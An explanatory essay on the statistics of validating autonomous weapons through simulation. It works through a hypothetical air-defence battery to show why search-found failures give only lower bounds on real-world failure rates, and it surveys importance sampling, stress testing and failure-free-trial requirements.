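# Whether Failures Found in Simulation Can Bound the Real-World Tail Risk of Autonomous Weapons

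## What a claim about rare weapon failures says

An autonomous weapon is one that, once active, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This definition comes from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive (number 3000.09) that sets American policy on such weapons. It includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop, as long as they can fire without waiting for the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has picked. Autonomous weapons in this sense have existed for decades. In the 1980s the Pentagon fielded the Patriot air-defence missile and the Navy's shipborne Close-In Weapon System, both of which can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

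The definition of an autonomous weapon is in dispute. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update the directive, but no new text appears to have come out by early December. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would extend the term to software that selects targets and commands other weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would keep the existing terms but tighten them. A missile battery that fires by itself is an autonomous weapon under either proposal.

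Any autonomous weapon may sometimes attack the wrong target, and the officials who decide whether to field it need some idea of how often. Engineers can run a search program in a simulator to find situations in which the weapon fails, and a good search will find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary testing. Such a finding shows that the weapon can fail, but the officials want an upper limit on how often it will fail in a real war, which is much harder to establish.

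Public argument about these weapons tends not to specify how often they fail. In a dispute with the Pentagon that came to a head in February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the military use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes his reason: "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." He may well be right, but nobody can test this claim until someone specifies what counts as a failure, how many failures per occasion are tolerable, and how sure one has to be.

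### Why simulators stand in for live trials

Suppose the weapon guards an airfield, and we worry that it will shoot at a friendly aircraft. A live trial requires a real battery and its crew, a closed range, and an aircraft to stand in for the friendly one. Testers won't fly a crewed airliner toward an armed battery, so they either use a drone or disconnect the launcher and record whether the battery would have fired. Each trial gives one result for one combination of weather, terrain, radar conditions and traffic. A substantial software change casts some doubt on earlier results.

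The problem is harder because no demonstration can prove that something will never happen. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, contrast this with a marksman, who can prove an ability by hitting a small target at 400 metres. Armies rely on screening and training, rather than proof, to keep infantrymen from shooting civilians. With an autonomous weapon, much of that burden moves to the design, and somebody has to produce evidence about the design. In practice, the evidence need only give reasonable confidence, but even this standard is unusual for defence programmes, whose familiar risk charts cover identified risks with a probability of around 5%. For autonomous systems, Tate and Sparrow expect programmes to have to show that unidentified catastrophic risks are extremely rare, with several zeros in the probability.

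A few hundred trials also cover only a small fraction of the possible conditions. If ten conditions matter and each can take five values, there are nearly ten million combinations. Testers of car tyres face the same problem, but they know which conditions matter and can expect grip to change smoothly from one to the next, so they can estimate the untested combinations from a modest number of well-chosen tests. Tate and Sparrow doubt that this will generally work for autonomous systems, because a small change in the input may produce a large change in behaviour, and nobody knows beforehand where this will happen.

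Simulators fill the gap by generating the aircraft, the radar echoes and the weather, and passing them to the battery's decision software or to a model of it. A run takes computing time but endangers no one, and engineers can repeat an in-flight emergency thousands of times with small variations. There are also calls for better physical testing. The White House asked for a roadmap that includes an AI test range for national security, and Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, urges the Pentagon to invest in testing environments. But it is hard to imagine a range that could stage hundreds of thousands of live encounters with one type of battery, and failures that matter can be rarer than one in that many encounters.

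### A hypothetical battery

The following case and all its numbers are hypothetical. An air-defence battery protects an airfield and has a mode in which it may fire by itself. A *demand* is one occasion on which the weapon must decide correctly, which for this battery is one friendly or civil aircraft entering the zone. A *failure*, or wrongful engagement, is firing on that aircraft.

| Quantity | Value |
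|---|---|
| Requirement | at most 1 wrongful engagement per 100,000 demands |
| Live trials so far | 300, without a failure |
| Simulated demands the programme can afford | 1,000,000 |
| Demands in one campaign | 20,000 |
| The one failing class that a search found | aircraft with a dead transponder in a steep descent |
| Assumed frequency of that class | 1 demand in 10,000 |
| Share of the class on which the battery fires | 5% |

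This definition of failure is much narrower than the official one. The Department of Defense counts any loss of intended function as a failure, whatever the cause, from coding errors to enemy jamming. It has a separate term, "unintended engagement", for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, such as a friendly aircraft. The department states that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean never engaging. A battery that never fired would meet the requirement in the table but let every attacker through, so the requirement covers only one of the battery's two possible errors. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", and the 1 in 100,000 applies only to the example.

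That figure limits the *failure probability per demand*, which is the chance that the battery fires on an aircraft taken at random from all the friendly and civil aircraft it will meet. Multiplying this probability by the number of demands gives the *expected failures* in a campaign. A battery exactly at the limit has 20,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.2 expected wrongful engagements per campaign, or an average of one every five similar campaigns. If failures occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given campaign is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or about 18%, even though the battery meets the requirement.

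Now the failing class. A transponder is the radio device on an aircraft that answers a radar's query with the aircraft's identity. When it is dead and the aircraft is descending steeply, perhaps because of the same electrical fault, the battery receives a picture not unlike that of an attack. The class contributes

1/10,000 × 5/100 = 5/1,000,000,

that is, 5 wrongful engagements per million demands. Over a campaign of 20,000 demands this comes to 0.1 expected wrongful engagements. The sum also works the other way round: a campaign brings two such aircraft on average, and the battery has a 5% chance of firing on each. A situation that almost nobody would think to test uses up half of what the requirement allows.

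Ordinary trials would very probably have missed it. If the 300 live trials were a random draw from the same traffic, they had about a 3% chance of including even one aircraft of this class. A million simulated demands drawn in the same way would include about 100 such aircraft and result in about five wrongful engagements.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and tails

A *lower bound* is a value that the true failure probability does not fall below. An *upper bound* is a value that it does not exceed, with some stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the procedure that produces the upper bound would, over many repetitions, give a figure at or above the truth at least 95 times in 100. If the two assumed numbers, 1 in 10,000 and 5%, are correct, the found class puts a lower bound of 5 in a million on the failure probability of the whole battery, because failures on other traffic can only add to that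 figure.

The requirement calls for an upper bound, which the discovered failure does not provide. For the battery to comply, the other 9,999 demands in every 10,000 must together contribute no more than a further 5 in a million. The search found no failures among those demands, but that may mean either that there are none or that it looked in the wrong places. If engineers repair the fault, they remove its known contribution, but the contribution from the other demands remains as uncertain as before.

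A failure probability per demand is also an average, so it doesn't show whether failures come in clusters. *Tail risk* is the risk from outcomes that are rare and very harmful, including many failures from one cause. Suppose that, instead of two aircraft with dead transponders arriving per campaign, none arrive in 99 campaigns out of 100, and in the remaining one a bad batch of equipment sends 200 of them into the zone. The class still makes up 1 demand in 10,000 over the long run, the failure probability per demand is still 5 in a million, and the expected number of wrongful engagements is still 0.1 per campaign. But the chance that a campaign has any wrongful engagement from this class falls from almost 10% to about 1%, and when it does happen there are around ten. A commander may fear the second pattern more. The per-demand figure is the same for both, so bounding the tail risk also requires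 knowing how failures cluster within a campaign and how much harm each does.

### From one simulated failure to a war

Getting from the diving aircraft in the simulator to a rate in combat takes four claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. A failure exists in the simulator.
2. The weapon has a certain failure rate in the simulator, under an assumed mix of situations.
3. It has a certain failure rate in reality, under the same mix.
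4. It has a certain failure rate in the war that actually takes place.

One simulated run is enough to show that a failure exists, without estimating any probabilities. The claim assumes only that the simulated battery makes its decisions as the programme intended and that the scoring software marks the right event as a failure. However, it applies only to the simulator. If the radar model misrepresents steep descents, the simulated battery may fail in a way that the real one never would.

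A failure rate in the simulator requires an *operational profile*, the probability distribution over the situations the weapon will meet in use. The 1 in 10,000 is part of this profile and has to come from traffic records, maintenance data or judgement, because simulation cannot produce it. The 5% comes from many simulated runs within the class, and it depends on the mix of speeds, angles and weather in those runs. A rate for the battery as a whole also requires knowing how often other kinds of traffic occur and how often the battery fails on them. Running the million feasible demands can show how often the simulated battery fails under the assumed profile. Running a million more would make that estimate more precise, but it would not make the profile or the radar model more accurate.

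*Simulation error* is the difference between the failure probability in the simulator and the failure probability in reality under the same profile. Suppose real radar returns are noisier than simulated ones, and the real battery fires on 10% of these aircraft. The class then contributes 10 in a million, which is the whole allowance. The real battery could equally fail less often than the simulated one. The live trials probably never included such an aircraft, so they offer little help in deciding which is true.

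In the last claim, the profile itself is open to doubt. War damages aircraft, and pilots may switch transponders off on purpose. An enemy who has studied the battery may imitate friendly traffic, leading the operators to change the battery's settings, so that the weapon in the field differs slightly from the one tested. If aircraft of the failing class make up 1 demand in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the 5% firing rate gives 50 wrongful engagements per million demands, or one expected in each campaign. If the chance of firing on each such aircraft is also twice as high, the class contributes 100 per million, which is ten times the limit, and two wrongful engagements are expected per campaign. A condition missing from the profile altogether is in effect given a probability of zero, and running more simulated demands does not correct that.

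## From a failure found by search to a failure rate in the simulator

A program that searches a simulator for failures can be doing one of three jobs, which Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, keep apart. Let x stand for everything in one simulated demand that the battery does not control, such as the aircraft's path, the state of its transponder and the radar noise. Let p(x) be the probability of x under the operational profile, and let F be the set of all x on which the battery wrongly fires. The three tasks are then:

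- *Falsification*: find any x in F.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: find the x in F with the highest p(x).
- *Failure probability estimation*: compute P(F), the total probability of everything in F.

Only the last gives a failure rate. The division is still used, for example in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which treats falsification as a source of counterexamples, not a proof of correctness.

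A falsification program needs the simulator, the safety requirement and a *cost function*, which measures how close a run came to failure. For two aircraft that must not collide, the usual cost is the smallest distance between them. For the battery, suppose that the software gives each aircraft a threat score and fires once the score passes 0.9. The cost is then 0.9 minus the highest score in the run. The program works as follows:

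1. Run the simulator on a batch of scenarios and compute the cost of each.
2. Make new scenarios by varying those with the lowest cost.
3. Repeat until a cost falls below zero or the budget runs out.

A successful search produces one failing scenario, which engineers can replay and study. If the search uses up its budget without finding a failure, they learn little. In a plain-language account of the survey, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure we can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

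Falsification also ignores p(x), so it may return failures that are too unlikely to matter much. For example, almost any battery will fire on a friendly fighter that switches off its transponder and dives on the launcher at full speed, but a friendly pilot is unlikely to do this. For this reason, *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) calls traditional falsification ill-suited to finding the failures most likely to happen on the road.

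### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing addresses this problem by penalizing the search for every improbable event it uses. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of a coming collision and tells them to climb or descend. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

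The inputs are a simulator, a probability model of the disturbances (here, how pilots fly when they have no warning to obey), a definition of failure and a measure of the miss distance. The search is a reinforcement-learning program, meaning one that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as compiled software whose internal state they could not see, so their program steered each run by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. One run goes like this:

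1. Reset the two aircraft to their starting positions.
2. At each time step, choose a seed, either a new one or one that did well in earlier runs.
3. Advance the simulator one step and add the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the reward. An improbable disturbance costs more than a likely one.
4. At the end, add a bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, or subtract the miss distance if they did not.
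5. Use the total to update the estimated value of each seed along the path.

After a fixed number of runs, the program returns the path with the highest total. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so among the failing paths, the most probable one has the highest total. If the gap between bonus and penalty is large enough, the program prioritizes finding a failure over finding a likely path.

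Lee and colleagues searched for failures of ACAS X from 100 starting configurations, with 2,000 runs each, and found near collisions in 18. In several of them, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the seconds between a warning and the pilot's response, so that one pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. The 18% is the share of starting configurations from which the search found a failure, not the failure rate of ACAS X. In the other 82, either no failure was possible or the search missed it. In two large sets of simulated encounters that were not steered towards failure, a later version failed about 1.7 and 3.6 times in 10,000.

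Finding the most likely failure doesn't give the failure rate either. Suppose the battery fails in one scenario that has a probability of 1 in a million, and in 10,000 variants of another scenario that each have a probability of 1 in a billion. Adaptive stress testing is designed to return the first, but the variants together are ten times as likely, at 10 in a million.

### Turning failures into a rate

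The obvious way to estimate P(F) is *Monte Carlo* sampling, which means drawing demands at random from the profile, running them and counting the failures. This is simple and covers the whole profile, but it takes many runs when failures are rare. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure probability of about 10⁻ʳ with an error of 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. For the battery's 5 in a million, that means about 20 million runs. The programme can run only one million, which would produce about five failures, give or take two.

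*Importance sampling* gets more information from each run by sampling dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correcting for the oversampling. The inputs are the simulator, the profile p and a second distribution q, the *proposal*, which makes dangerous scenarios more likely.

1. Draw n scenarios from q and run each one.
2. Give each failing run the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and each safe run zero.
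3. Add up the results and divide by n.

In symbols, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × I(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i failed and 0 if it did not. A scenario x turns up with probability q(x) and counts for p(x)/q(x) if it fails, so on average it contributes p(x), exactly what it should. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every failing scenario that can occur under the profile. The spread of the weighted results gives a standard error, which is the usual measure of how far the estimate may be off by chance.

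Suppose a search on the battery makes 1,000 runs and produces 400 wrongful engagements. All the runs involve steeply descending aircraft with dead transponders, and the search concentrates on the steepest dives.

| Traffic | Frequency under the profile | Runs | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing class, steepest dives | 1 in 100,000 | 800 | 400 |
| Failing class, other dives | 9 in 100,000 | 200 | 0 |
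| All other traffic | 99,990 in 100,000 | 0 | not tested |

The battery failed in 40% of the runs, but that figure depends on where the search looked. The steepest dives took up 80% of the runs and make up 1 demand in 100,000, so each failure has a weight of (1/100,000)/0.8, or 1/80,000. The estimate is

(1/1,000) × 400 × 1/80,000 = 5/1,000,000.

The class contributes an estimated 5 in a million to the failure rate in the simulator, with a relative standard error of about 4%. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 100 million runs for the same precision.

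Differences of this size occur in practice too. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images. The estimated failure probability, which accounts for how likely each angle and distance of approach was, was 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of runs.

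Reweighting works only if someone can compute q(x), the probability that the search would produce a given scenario. Many search programs choose each new scenario based on earlier results, without recording this probability. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), which uses a generative model to steer sampling towards failures, notes that realistic testing rarely provides the explicit probabilities that classical importance sampling needs. A contractor who supplies 400 failures without those probabilities has provided examples to learn from, but not enough information to calculate a failure rate. The weights also contain p(x), so any error in the assumed profile carries over into the estimate.

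### Why the failures found give only a lower bound

The last row of the table is the problem. Call the part of F that the search has found A. Since F consists of A and whatever other failures exist,

P(F) = P(A) + P(F outside A) ≥ P(A).

The second term can't be negative, so P(A) is a lower bound. For the battery, the bound is again 5 in a million, or about 4.6 in a million if we allow for sampling error.

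The 1,000 runs give no comparable upper bound on P(F). Two versions of the battery could behave identically on aircraft with dead transponders in steep descents, while one never fires on any other friendly aircraft and the other fires on all of them. The runs would come out the same for both, so no analysis of those runs could tell the two versions apart. The runs show only that P(F) is between 5 in a million and nearly 1.

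Any useful upper bound therefore needs an argument about the traffic the search left out. Engineers can sample that traffic at random, prove that the software never fires on it, or assume something about the shape of F that lets them infer its extent from the known failures.

Even a proof holds only for the conditions it covers. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a neural network that drives a simulated car up a hill. Other researchers had proved that the network meets its performance target from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random initial speed, it missed the target about 16 times in a million.

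### When the sampler misses a region

An importance sampler that visits all kinds of traffic gives an estimate of the failure rate that is correct on average, but the estimate can still be too low in almost every run.

Suppose, for this passage only, that the battery has a second fault. It fires on 2% of friendly helicopters that appear suddenly from behind a ridge, and these make up 1 demand in 1,000. The fault adds 20 failures per million demands, bringing the true total to 25 per million. The search has not found this fault, and its proposal assigns just 1 run in 10,000 to such helicopters and nearly all the rest to diving aircraft.

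In a batch of 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one wrongful engagement of a helicopter is about 0.2%. In the other 99.8% of batches, the engineers get an estimate of around 5 in a million with a standard error of 4%. Both numbers look excellent, but the estimate is only a fifth of the true rate. In the rare batch that includes a helicopter failure, that single run has a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to about 1 in 100. The average over all batches is the true rate of 25 in a million, but hardly any batch comes near it. The engineers can't detect this problem from the standard error, because they compute it from the runs they have, which almost never include the helicopter failures that would make it large.

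*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this. In its setup, a single random quantity X has a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on γ, so it concentrates on the upper failure region. As γ grows and failures become rarer, the true relative error of the estimate grows exponentially, while the error an engineer would calculate from the sample very probably grows much more slowly. With γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the upper region has a probability of about 32 in a million and the lower one about 159 in a million. A sampler centred on 4 will almost never draw a value below −3.6, so it estimates the failure probability at about 32 in a million when the true value is about 191 in a million.

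The same thing happened in their experiments. On a problem with two failure regions, a simple version of the standard cross-entropy method that could concentrate on only one place gave an estimate about 50% too low, even though its calculated relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in estimating how often a language model produces harmful text, where a sampler can make the rare event more frequent while the estimate of the event's probability collapses.

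An easy precaution is to draw part of the sample from the profile. If half of the battery's million runs are ordinary random demands, q(x) is at least half of p(x) everywhere, and no weight can exceed 2. Those 500,000 demands would include about 500 of the helicopters and around ten wrongful engagements, so the engineers would very probably notice the second fault. A fault that causes only one wrongful engagement per million demands would still go undetected with a probability of about 60%. The precaution limits how much a search can miss, but that limit again depends on the number of random runs.

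### Upper bounds with a certificate

Arief and colleagues try to get an upper bound without that many random runs by overestimating on purpose. Their method, Deep-PrAE, sorts scenarios from any conventional search into failing and safe. A neural network then learns a region meant to contain every failure, including those the search missed. The method finds the most likely point in each separate part of this region and samples around those points. These samples give an estimate of the region's probability. Because the region contains F, the estimate errs on the high side, apart from a sampling error that the method controls.

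The difficult step is making sure that the region includes failures nobody has seen. Deep-PrAE assumes that if a scenario fails, every scenario at least as extreme in all respects fails too, a property called *orthogonal monotonicity*. Under this assumption, if a scenario is safe, all milder ones must be too. The method rules out only scenarios it can prove safe in this way and treats the rest as possible failures. The mathematics also assumes that the disturbances are normally distributed, although Arief and colleagues say it extends to mixtures of normals and to other distributions whose extreme values are similarly rare.

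When the assumption holds, the method saves a lot of simulation time. For a simulated car following another vehicle, it needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check a crash rate of 1 in 100 million, while plain Monte Carlo would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. In the problem with two failure regions, the upper bound was valid every time, even though the first batch of scenarios came from the flawed cross-entropy sampler. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an extended version of the method.

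The assumption is plausible for a car whose leader brakes harder and harder, but doubtful for the battery. If the battery does not fire on an airliner in a fast descent with heavy radar noise, monotonicity implies that it will also spare everything slower and shallower with less noise, including many of the helicopters behind the ridge. If it does fire on some of these, the "upper bound" leaves them out and may be too low. Tate and Sparrow warn that small changes in input may produce large changes in an autonomous system's behaviour, which counts against this kind of assumption in general. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee for systems that violate monotonicity, and suggest looking for a transformation of the inputs that would restore it.

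In a later talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) added two practical limits. The bound becomes loose when scenarios have many dimensions, and it may be hard to guarantee that the region contains all failures. Arief recommends the method when an upper bound is enough, but not when someone needs an accurate rate. The method therefore suits a requirement like the battery's, provided the bound is tight enough to fall below it.

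*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead offers a guarantee that, with a stated probability, an importance-sampling estimate from a finite number of runs lies within a stated distance of the true value. Any such guarantee needs a limit on the weight a single unseen run could have. In the helicopter example, one missing failure has 800,000 times the weight of each failure in the sample.

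### How accurate the methods are

Researchers usually test these methods on problems whose true failure probability they know, either from theory or from a huge number of plain runs. Sinha and colleagues compared three methods, giving each the same number of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000 depending on the problem. Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps. For the battery, the first step might be a threat score above 0.5, the second a score above 0.6 given that it has passed 0.5, and so on. Six steps with a probability of about 13% each give a failure probability of about 5 in a million. Neural bridge sampling, their own method, replaces the sharp steps with gradual ones, uses the slope of the safety measure to move towards failure, and trains a neural network to make the search space easier to explore.

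The figures below are relative mean-square errors over ten trials. An error of 0.01 means being off by about 10%, and a method that always estimated zero would have an error of exactly 1.

| Problem | True failures per million | Monte Carlo | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test function | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Hill-climbing car | 16 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.095 |
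| Rocket landing, first design | 23 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

On the artificial function and the first rocket, plain Monte Carlo was no more accurate than always estimating a failure rate of zero. Neural bridge sampling was the most accurate method on every problem, but it was still off by about 30% on the hill-climbing car, where multilevel splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo. The car's failures form a thin, irregular region that is hard to explore, and an engineer testing a new system doesn't know beforehand what shape its failure region has. The theoretical guarantee for neural bridge sampling assumes a very large sample and a search that has mixed thoroughly through the space, which is close to assuming that the search has missed nothing. It also assumes that the operating distribution is known.

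Bayesian safety validation, a method from Moss and colleagues, is for simulators too slow to run even 50,000 times. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next runs. On three artificial problems with two inputs each, it estimated the failure probability to within 1% from 999 runs. Fitting the same model to runs spread evenly or at random gave errors from below 1% to 58%.

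Moss and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by switching some off, on a problem with two separate failure regions and only 90 runs. When the method searched only for predicted failures, 71% of its runs failed, more than with any other setting, and its estimate of the failure probability was off by 22%. When it searched only where the model was uncertain, 4% of its runs failed and the estimate was off by 4%. The full method, 30% of whose runs failed, was slightly more accurate than that. A high yield of failures is therefore not a reliable sign of a good estimate, at least when the failures lie in more than one region.

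*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing and of a diffusion-based failure sampler on a commercial self-driving truck system. Both methods found rare failures where Monte Carlo testing found none. Arief reports that an importance sampler built on deep learning cut the number of samples needed to about a quarter across eight simulated driving scenarios. In the review *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers who test automated driving said they already use techniques like multilevel splitting. They named the high number of dimensions in realistic scenarios as a key limitation.

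None of these tests involved a weapon. The lower-bound argument applies unchanged to the battery, because it depends only on arithmetic. The accuracy figures do not carry over, because they depend on the number and shape of a system's failure regions. A battery facing several aircraft, jamming and changing weather has far more than two inputs.

### Which kind of testing makes the weapon safer

Engineers test to find and repair faults as well as to measure the failure rate. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show that whether a directed search finds faults better than random trials depends on where the fault lies. They adapt a model from software engineering to self-driving cars, and its mathematics applies equally to the battery.

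Suppose the system has one fault, which causes failures with probability r per demand. If testers find it, they repair it completely and introduce no new one. After t random demands, the chance that they have missed it is (1 − r)ᵗ, so the expected failure probability that remains is

r × (1 − r)ᵗ.

In directed testing, the testers divide the traffic into classes and run tᵢ tests in class i. If each test in that class reveals the fault with probability dᵢ, the expected remainder is

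r × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

If the fault is spread evenly over all the classes, directed testing does better than random testing only if its scenarios trigger the fault more often than ordinary traffic does. If the fault sits in one class and the testers give all n classes equal attention, directed testing does better when that class makes up much less than 1/n of real traffic and worse when it makes up much more.

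With 10,000 simulated demands and 1,000 classes of traffic, directed testing can run each class ten times. The firing rate in the dead-transponder class is 5%, so ten runs have a 40% chance of finding the fault. This lowers the expected failure probability from 5 to 3 in a million. Random testing with the same number of demands would find the fault only about 5% of the time and leave an expected failure probability of 4.8 in a million.

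The fault could instead occur in ordinary traffic. If airliners on the standard approach make up half of all demands and the battery fires on 1 in 10,000 of them, the failure rate is 50 per million demands. Ten directed runs will almost certainly miss this fault. Random testing includes about 5,000 such airliners and has a 39% chance of finding it, which lowers the expected rate to about 30 per million. A test team that concentrates on exotic cases may therefore leave the larger risk in place.

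The number of faults repaired is also a bad measure of progress. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, which found that over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. One fault that causes a failure every five years causes as many failures as a thousand of these. If a search has found hundreds of faults in the battery, the programme still needs to know how often each would cause a failure before it can say how much safer the repairs have made the battery.

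## How many failure-free trials a very low failure rate requires

The most direct way to get an upper bound is to draw demands at random from the operational profile, run the battery on them and see no failures. If the battery fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, it gets through one demand without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n demands with probability

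(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high p makes a long clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against a high p. For 95% confidence, we look for the p at which the clean run would have had a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Any larger p would make the run less likely still, so this p is the upper bound. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is very nearly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Therefore

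p ≈ 3/n, or n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The battery's 300 clean live trials give an upper bound of 3/300, or 1 in 100. Showing that the battery meets the requirement of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean trials, or 82 years at ten live trials a day. The 300 trials barely separate good batteries from bad ones. A battery that fires on 1 friendly aircraft in 1,000, a hundred times the limit, would have a 74% chance of passing them all.

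To be likely to pass the longer test, a battery must also be much better than required. One with a true rate of 5 in a million, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 demands without a failure. For a 90% chance, a battery needs a rate of about 0.35 in a million, nearly thirty times lower than the limit. The programme can plan to allow a failure or two, but the same bound then takes about 474,000 demands with one failure and about 630,000 with two.

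### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before autonomous weapons became a policy question. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long to test software whose probability of failure must be no more than 1 in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so a test would have to run about that long to expect even one failure.

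| Copies running at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A statistically satisfactory test would take longer, because it has to observe more than one failure.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether *reliability growth models* could shorten the test. These models estimate the latest version's failure rate by extrapolating from how the rate fell as engineers repaired earlier faults. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one fault removed to 0.0008 with six removed. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

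Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that has to decide only once a month and that a computer can test in a tenth of a second per decision. Such a system would need an expected 16 days of testing for the same requirement. They warn that systems that decide rarely usually take longer to run per decision, and that somebody has to check each answer. The battery is closer to this kind of system than to a flight controller. If ten friendly aircraft enter its zone every hour, the limit of 1 failure in 100,000 demands works out to 1 failure in 10,000 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. A simulator can run 300,000 such demands within the programme's budget, but a test range cannot.

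Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*. Littlewood and Strigini showed that for an assessor who starts out knowing nothing, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

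t₀/(t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. When t equals t₀, this is one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion hours require a billion clean hours first.

The same formula works approximately if we count demands instead of hours. After 300 clean demands, an assessor with no other knowledge should put the chance of completing a campaign of 20,000 demands without a wrongful engagement at 300/20,300, or 1.5%. After 300,000 clean demands, that chance rises to 94%. Other knowledge can justify a higher figure, but only to the extent that it is strong. In another of their examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand hours, so the assessor essentially has to believe that the system meets the goal before the test begins.

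In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found their basic message still valid. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the British reactor Sizewell B needed a failure probability of at most 1 in 10 million per demand, and the one for a newer proposed design needed at most 1 in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on how low a software failure probability anyone can demonstrate. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can feasibly collect.

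Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research institute RAND. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would require driving until about 96 people had died, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety from fatal accidents by test-driving before release. Unlike carmakers, who can test on the roads where their cars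 will operate, a battery's operators cannot collect wartime demands in peacetime.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

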